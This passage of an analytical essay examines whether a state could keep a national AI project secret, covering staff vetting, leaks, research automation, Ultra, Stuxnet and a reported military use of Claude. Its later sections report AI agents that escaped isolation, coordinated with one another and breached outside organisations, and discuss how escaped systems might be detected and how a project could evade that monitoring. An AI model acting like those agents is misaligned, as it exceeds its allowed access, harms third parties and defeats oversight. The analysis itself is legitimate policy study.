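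Harris and Harris think the security risk is serious enough to justify strict vetting. Former intelligence officers told them that the Chinese state pressures people abroad through their families, first by limiting a relative's medical care or career and later by seizing property or imprisoning relatives. One former official described a power cut that took down the internet at Berkeley. Chinese students in one dormitory panicked, he said, because they had to check in at set times and feared a parent's medicine might not arrive if they didn't.

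The story is second-hand, and we can't tell from it how many researchers face such pressure, let alone how many give in to it. Harris and Harris acknowledge that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American technology and that the project would lose some of its best people if vetting were strict. A rule about nationality also wouldn't have stopped the atomic spies at Los Alamos, none of whom was a Soviet citizen.

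A rival that works out who has joined the project also gets a list of people to recruit. Harris and Harris warn that the companies hire largely through friendships, many of them visible online, so a spy who identifies three members of a team can guess several more. False names like those in Shenzhen would make this only a little harder, because hundreds of people in the field have seen one another speak at conferences and could recognise each other by sight, as the engineer did with his old colleagues.

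The project would also have to watch its own staff. Anne Neuberger, who became the chief risk officer of the National Security Agency after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that trusted insiders could be a threat. It began to look for unusual behaviour, and now requires two authorised people to approve decisions that involve sensitive data. These measures may stop one person from copying the model weights, but they do very little to keep somebody from telling a friend about a training method.

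### Credit and conscience

Researchers who join a classified project give up public credit, at least for a while. A five-year gap in a young scientist's publications can look like a lack of achievement, and she may have to watch an outside team announce her best idea as new. The mathematicians at GCHQ lived with that for decades. A government can offer private prizes and the satisfaction of serving the country. Stalin's government gave Kurchatov and his colleagues many honours after the first Soviet bomb worked, but it had also prepared a list of scientists to arrest if the bomb failed, and few AI researchers would want to work on those terms.

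The project could let its staff publish harmless work, which would also hide that they had joined. But people in the same field can learn a lot from which subjects an expert chooses. Lin's team may have needed patents for ordinary reasons, but the filings still showed that ASML's former head of light sources was working on the same kind of light in Shanghai.

Staff who think a project is dangerous or badly run are harder to satisfy. During one laboratory tour, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside to discuss the recommendations that Harris's report had made to the government. Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security, and OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. Soon afterwards he published the essays that popularised the idea of a government project. On a classified project, the researcher or Aschenbrenner could have gone to prison for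 discussing the wrong details with an outsider. The threat of prison would deter many people, though it did not deter Snowden.

Researchers can reveal something even if they obey the law. Suppose that six people known for their work on AI safety join a government project, and five of them resign in the same month and refuse to say why. Outsiders would reasonably suspect a dispute about danger, and might conclude that the project had built something powerful enough to cause one. They could be wrong, because people also resign for other reasons, such as bad managers. But a foreign government that was already worried might act before it found out. The project could reduce the risk by taking internal objections seriously, perhaps through the kind of dissent channel that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, so that fewer people felt they had to leave.

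### Fewer researchers, more chips

Nearly all these problems would shrink if the project needed only a few dozen people. It could choose them from those who already had clearances, skip most of the interviews and leave well-known researchers in their current jobs. Kokotajlo expects something like this inside private companies, because he thinks AI systems will do more and more of the research. Those systems would avoid the problems of human recruits because they have no professional profiles, do not want prizes and have no relatives who could be threatened.

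There is some evidence that this has begun. Employees of leading laboratories told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI had written as much as half of their laboratory's code, and that they expected the share to reach 75% by the end of the year. These employees are anonymous, and writing code is only part of research. Somebody still has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

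If a project needed 300 researchers and AI took over half of their work without supervision, the project would still have to hide 150 people. With 90% of the work automated, it would have to hide 30. But if experienced researchers still have to choose what to work on and judge whether the results make sense, the people who remain will be the senior ones, whose absence is easiest to notice. A state could get around this by letting them advise part-time while they kept their public jobs.

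AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. If they used a fifth of a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a training run that would have taken 90 days on the full cluster would take about 112. To avoid the delay, a state would need a bigger cluster, with more of the power and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. It would then be less exposed to leaks by staff but more likely to have the site detected, a risk it can estimate much better than the risk of a leak.

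The AI researchers would also keep records. A scientist who defects can repeat what she remembers, which on a compartmentalised project may be only a small part of the work. A system that runs thousands of experiments usually stores the instructions, results and reasons for each one, because the next experiment depends on them. One of the thirty remaining people could copy this whole history in an afternoon unless the project split the records among separate systems, as Groves split up the blueprints. Splitting them would slow the research somewhat.

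## Whether a capability can be used without being revealed

A government gets little from a secret AI system that it never uses, but each use gives someone outside the project evidence of what the system can do. Suppose a model can find a way into the computers that run a foreign port. Until officials use it, only a spy or a leaker can reveal that ability. Once they use it to stop the port's cranes, the port's engineers can search the logs for the cause and have good reason to call in experts.

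How cautious the officials should be depends on how long they need the secret to last. Suppose, to use invented figures, that they can use the model once a week, that each careless use carries a 10% risk of exposing it, and that exposure makes it worthless. If they use it every week, they can expect about ten uses in total. If they instead wait for a good cover story, which comes one week in four and cuts the risk to 2%, they can expect about 32 uses over 200 weeks. But they get only two or three uses in the first ten weeks, compared with six or seven if they are careless, and after a year the two totals are nearly equal. A government that needed the secret for only a year would therefore gain very little from such caution.

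### What different uses expose

A government is least likely to reveal a model's capabilities when it uses the model to analyse information. For example, a model could translate intercepted messages and summarise them for a few officials, who don't need to know whether a linguist or a machine did the work. The main risk comes when someone acts on the summary, because an adversary may then ask how the government got the information.

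A government can hide an AI model's role in a design by crediting people with the work. If a model designs a quieter submarine propeller, the navy can credit its own engineers, and an enemy who photographs the propeller in dry dock learns its shape but not who designed it. The story would become less believable if the same small office produced better propellers, radars and batteries in a single year.

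Cyber operations are riskier because the attacker usually leaves evidence behind. The victim can study the attack code, repair the flaw it used and warn everyone else who runs the same software. But the flaw alone doesn't show that an AI model found it, because a talented person might have found it too. Security companies would probably attribute one previously unknown flaw to a good team of hackers. If they traced sixty in a year to the same attacker, they would start to suspect that AI was finding them.

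Open military action draws the most observers. Anyone can see that a raid succeeded, and foreign officers will study it for years. But its success also depends on pilots, informants, weather and luck, so those officers may struggle to tell what an AI model contributed.

### Ultra

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, especially German ciphers produced on Enigma machines. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, an English country house, read a large part of this traffic from 1940. About 9,000 people worked there by early 1945. Most of the public learned of their success only in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, an air force officer who had helped run Ultra, published *The Ultra Secret*.

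The British acted on Ultra all the time, so they had to protect the secret in the field as well as at Bletchley Park. Special units delivered the decrypted messages to a few senior commanders and made sure nobody kept copies. A commander was not allowed to act on a message unless the enemy would have another explanation for what he did. For example, before the British attacked a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they often sent an aircraft to fly where the crews could see it, so that survivors could report that a plane had found them.

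This rule used up flying hours and sometimes let a convoy reach port while the British waited for a plane or for clear weather. Because few people were allowed to read the intelligence, other officers fought without information their own side had. Winterbotham's book helped spread a story that Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry in November 1940 rather than risk the secret. Historians have largely rejected this story, because the codebreakers had not clearly identified Coventry as the target in time.

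The rules could also fail by accident. In June 1941 the Admiralty knew from decrypts where a group of German supply ships lay. It chose to leave two of them alone so that the losses would look less suspicious, but British warships came across both by chance, and the Germans lost them too. The German navy investigated and concluded that its cipher was safe. That confidence protected Ultra at least as much as the British rules did. But the navy still had some doubts, and in February 1942 it gave its Atlantic submarines a more complicated machine. The British could read almost none of their signals until December.

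An AI project could copy the rule about cover. If a model spots a hidden missile launcher in satellite images, the air force can fly a drone past the launcher before striking, so that the drone appears to have found it. But much of the model's value may come from its speed. If the model finds the launcher in four seconds and the drone takes forty minutes to arrive, the launcher may have moved by then.

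### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had made it, though neither government has officially confirmed this. Its makers designed it to stay hidden. It did damage only where it found the particular equipment the plant used. It also worked gradually and showed the operators normal readings, so that broken centrifuges would be blamed on bad parts or clumsy work. Symantec, an American security company, later found a version that was in circulation by November 2007, so the operation probably stayed hidden for more than two and a half years.

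These precautions also had drawbacks. Somebody had to learn the plant's layout in detail to make the software so selective. Keeping the damage gradual also limited it. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, while thousands of others remained.

Later versions of Stuxnet spread much more aggressively between computers, presumably because the makers needed a new way into the plant, and they reached tens of thousands of machines that had nothing to do with the plant. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found Stuxnet while investigating a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. By November, Symantec's analysts and Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, had worked out from the code what kind of machinery it attacked.

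Stuxnet's victims had a complete copy of the weapon, and once one company had shared it, experts anywhere could take it apart. Codebreaking, by contrast, left no trace in the sunken convoys it had located, so German investigators could only guess how the convoys had been found.

### A commercial model in a secret raid

The best-documented case of classified AI use involves a commercially available model. The Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Since March 2025, the department has also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. It was publicly known that the department used Claude, but particular uses were secret.

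On 3 January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. President Trump announced it within hours and said the lights had gone out across most of the city because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then said the operation had used more than 150 aircraft. Neither remark mentioned AI, but Rinehart (2026), in *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, thinks they were specific enough to make attentive people at Anthropic ask whether the military had used their technology.

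Anthropic could not look this up. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the company cannot see what the military asks Claude. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores either. According to a Semafor report quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, an Anthropic official instead raised the raid at a regular meeting with Palantir, the data company whose platform had given officials access to Claude. A Palantir executive left thinking that Anthropic disapproved.

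Accounts of that conversation differ. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic had contacted Palantir to raise concerns. The California court found that the government's records do not show whether the official was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Both sides agree that Amodei later told the department Anthropic had no objection.

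On 13 February, 41 days after the Venezuela raid, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. The Journal cited unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *US used Anthropic’s AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*. Two days later, The Indian Express' *AI in warfare* (2026) noted that none of the Pentagon, the White House, Anthropic or Palantir had confirmed it.

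By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over the terms of use for Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued in two courts. A California court ruled for Anthropic in August, but an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September under a different law.

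The lawsuits put much on the public record. Anthropic itself submitted the press reports that named the Maduro raid, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The Washington judges referred to it less specifically, as a "sensitive overseas military operation". Martinez's *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (2026) reports that court documents also listed some of Claude's ordinary classified work, such as summarising threat assessments and translating intercepted material. Despite the headline, Martinez acknowledges that nobody has disclosed what Claude did in the raid. More may emerge, since Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

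Other information came out through a separate lawsuit and the press. The Intercept sued for records of the military's agreements with AI companies, and on 8 September it published what it had obtained. The records show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). In October former officials and contractors told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They regarded Claude as a critical tool for sorting vast quantities of information, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC story as republished by MyJoyOnline. The Pentagon answered the BBC's questions by announcing that it had stopped using Claude.

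The Pentagon also disclosed a lot voluntarily. On 1 May it named seven companies that would supply AI for its classified networks (Noury 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). The press had reported Google's agreement three days earlier (The Telegraph India, *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*). In September officials described moving classified work from Claude to other models, some of them tuned for military use (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, then said publicly that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without affecting operations (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

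A foreign intelligence service that read all this would know which companies supply the Pentagon, what sorts of work their models do, and roughly when one replaced another, but not what Claude was asked to do on the night of 3 January or whether the raid would have gone differently without it. The technical barriers seem to have worked, since even Claude's maker couldn't see the requests. The press and the courts learned of Claude's use because people talked and two organisations fell out.

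A state laboratory would avoid some of this, because it would have no supplier to sue it and public records law exempts properly classified contracts. But its staff would still watch the news and wonder whether their model was involved. If the officers who use the model tell them, more people will know, and if nobody tells them, the engineers can't learn from the model's mistakes.

Claude's public availability also made the leak less serious. Any government could already buy the commercial version and test how well it read documents, so the leak revealed only that the Pentagon had used a familiar capability in the raid. If the model had belonged to a classified project, foreign governments would have learned from the same story that it existed and worked well enough for generals to rely on.

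### Agents that expose themselves

An AI agent can also reveal a capability when nobody has decided to use it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face publicly announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

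The public learned much more on 26 August, when OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own logs. A classified project would not publish such a report, so its victim might know for years only that somebody very capable had broken in.

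Another of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, but this became public only in September. Anthropic took a similar time to disclose its own incidents. On 30 July it said that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If an intrusion breaks nothing, the log that records it can probably go unread for months.

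Discovering one use of a capability can also expose earlier ones. After the Hugging Face attack, researchers found that in the preceding months OpenAI's models had taken over a German website and put hundreds of harmful packages on RubyGems, a public library of software, according to Burg and Jekielek. Once investigators knew that AI agents did such things, they could look again at events that had seemed minor or unexplained. Similarly, if a victim caught one of a classified project's agents in November, investigators might connect it with intrusions from the spring.

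*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve traces by which outsiders might notice AI systems that have escaped human control. The list draws on the research literature and interviews with 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source intelligence. The experts put most trust in patterns in a system's behavior. One is that an intruder does far more than its task requires. Another is a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as an attack as sophisticated as a major intelligence service's but with a trivial aim. Nonstop activity at inhuman speed is a weaker sign because it is easy to imitate.

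Bollinger and colleagues also want to monitor internet traffic between agents and the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models, which they consider the most reliable place to detect a rogue agent. This monitoring would be little use against a classified project, which could run its model on its own chips and send the cloud companies nothing. They acknowledge that outsiders can see less as systems move onto their owners' machines. Their study is about loss of control rather than secret state projects, and nobody has tested its methods on a confirmed case. Still, a state can hide its traffic more easily than an agent's strange behaviour inside somebody else's computer.

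The victim of a skilled intrusion with no obvious purpose might wrongly blame a rival government or a criminal gang. The state that owned the agent would then have to choose between admitting that it had lost control of a secret system and letting an innocent party take the blame. It could explain privately to an ally, but staying silent would be very dangerous if the victim was a nuclear power that thought it was under attack.

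A government could resist disclosure in a lawsuit more easily than a company could. Burg and Jekielek report that a non-profit group sued OpenAI on 29 September to stop its models from getting into other people's systems without permission. A government facing such a suit could ask the court to exclude evidence on national security grounds, but that would not stop a foreign security company that had found the agent's code from publishing an analysis.

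The surest protection is to keep the agents off the internet. A secure site would do this anyway to protect the model weights, although OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be in an isolated environment. But a model built for cyber operations must eventually reach other people's computers, and its operators will then have to trust it to attack only the targets they chose.

### A system that only improves its successor

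The project could avoid nearly all these risks by using its system only to help build the next one. Commanders would not act on the system's output, victims of cyberattacks would not have copies of its code, and its agents would not need a connection to the outside world. A rival could still photograph the building, study the budget or bribe a member of staff, but it would have no results outside the project to examine.

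While the state kept the system secret by not using it, it would get no intelligence, weapons or help in a crisis from it. It would also give up some uses that most people would welcome. Suppose the system finds a serious flaw in software that the country's own hospitals use. If the project reports the flaw, the software company will want to know who found it, and a steady stream of such reports would be suspicious even if they were anonymous. If the project doesn't report it, a criminal may find the same flaw and shut the hospitals down.

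The developers would also learn much less about how their system behaves in ordinary work. The Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million of its staff had used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, within five months and had sent it tens of millions of requests, according to OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI*. So many users find faults that a few hundred researchers would miss, because they ask badly worded questions and upload the wrong files. The project could replace some of this feedback with tests, such as asking the system to find known flaws in old software or to prove theorems that a computer can check. Such tests can show that the system is getting better at research, but they reveal less about how it would handle unclear requests from a tired officer.

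The armed forces also couldn't just switch the system on when they needed it. The Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude after Trump ordered it to, partly because Claude was deeply embedded in Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence data. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such tools are "not just plug and play". If removing a familiar model takes that long, connecting one that nobody outside the project has seen could take longer, and the technicians who did the work would have to know it existed.

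Kokotajlo would prefer the leading AI companies to move resources from automated AI research to customers and medicine, according to Burg and Jekielek. He shares Hadshar and Davidson's worry that a small group could use such systems to control the country, and he is wary of nationalisation because it would shift that power to the president.

Waiting makes sense for the state only while it expects the next system to be much better than the present one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that today's system could produce 100 useful results a year, and that a year spent only on research would lead to a successor that produces 1,000. Officials who wait lose 100 results now and gain 900 the following year. If the successor would produce only 150, they lose 100 to gain 50, and should have used the first system. They may not know how good the successor will be until the year is over. If a hostage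 crisis begins during that year, a president who knows about the system will want to use it immediately.
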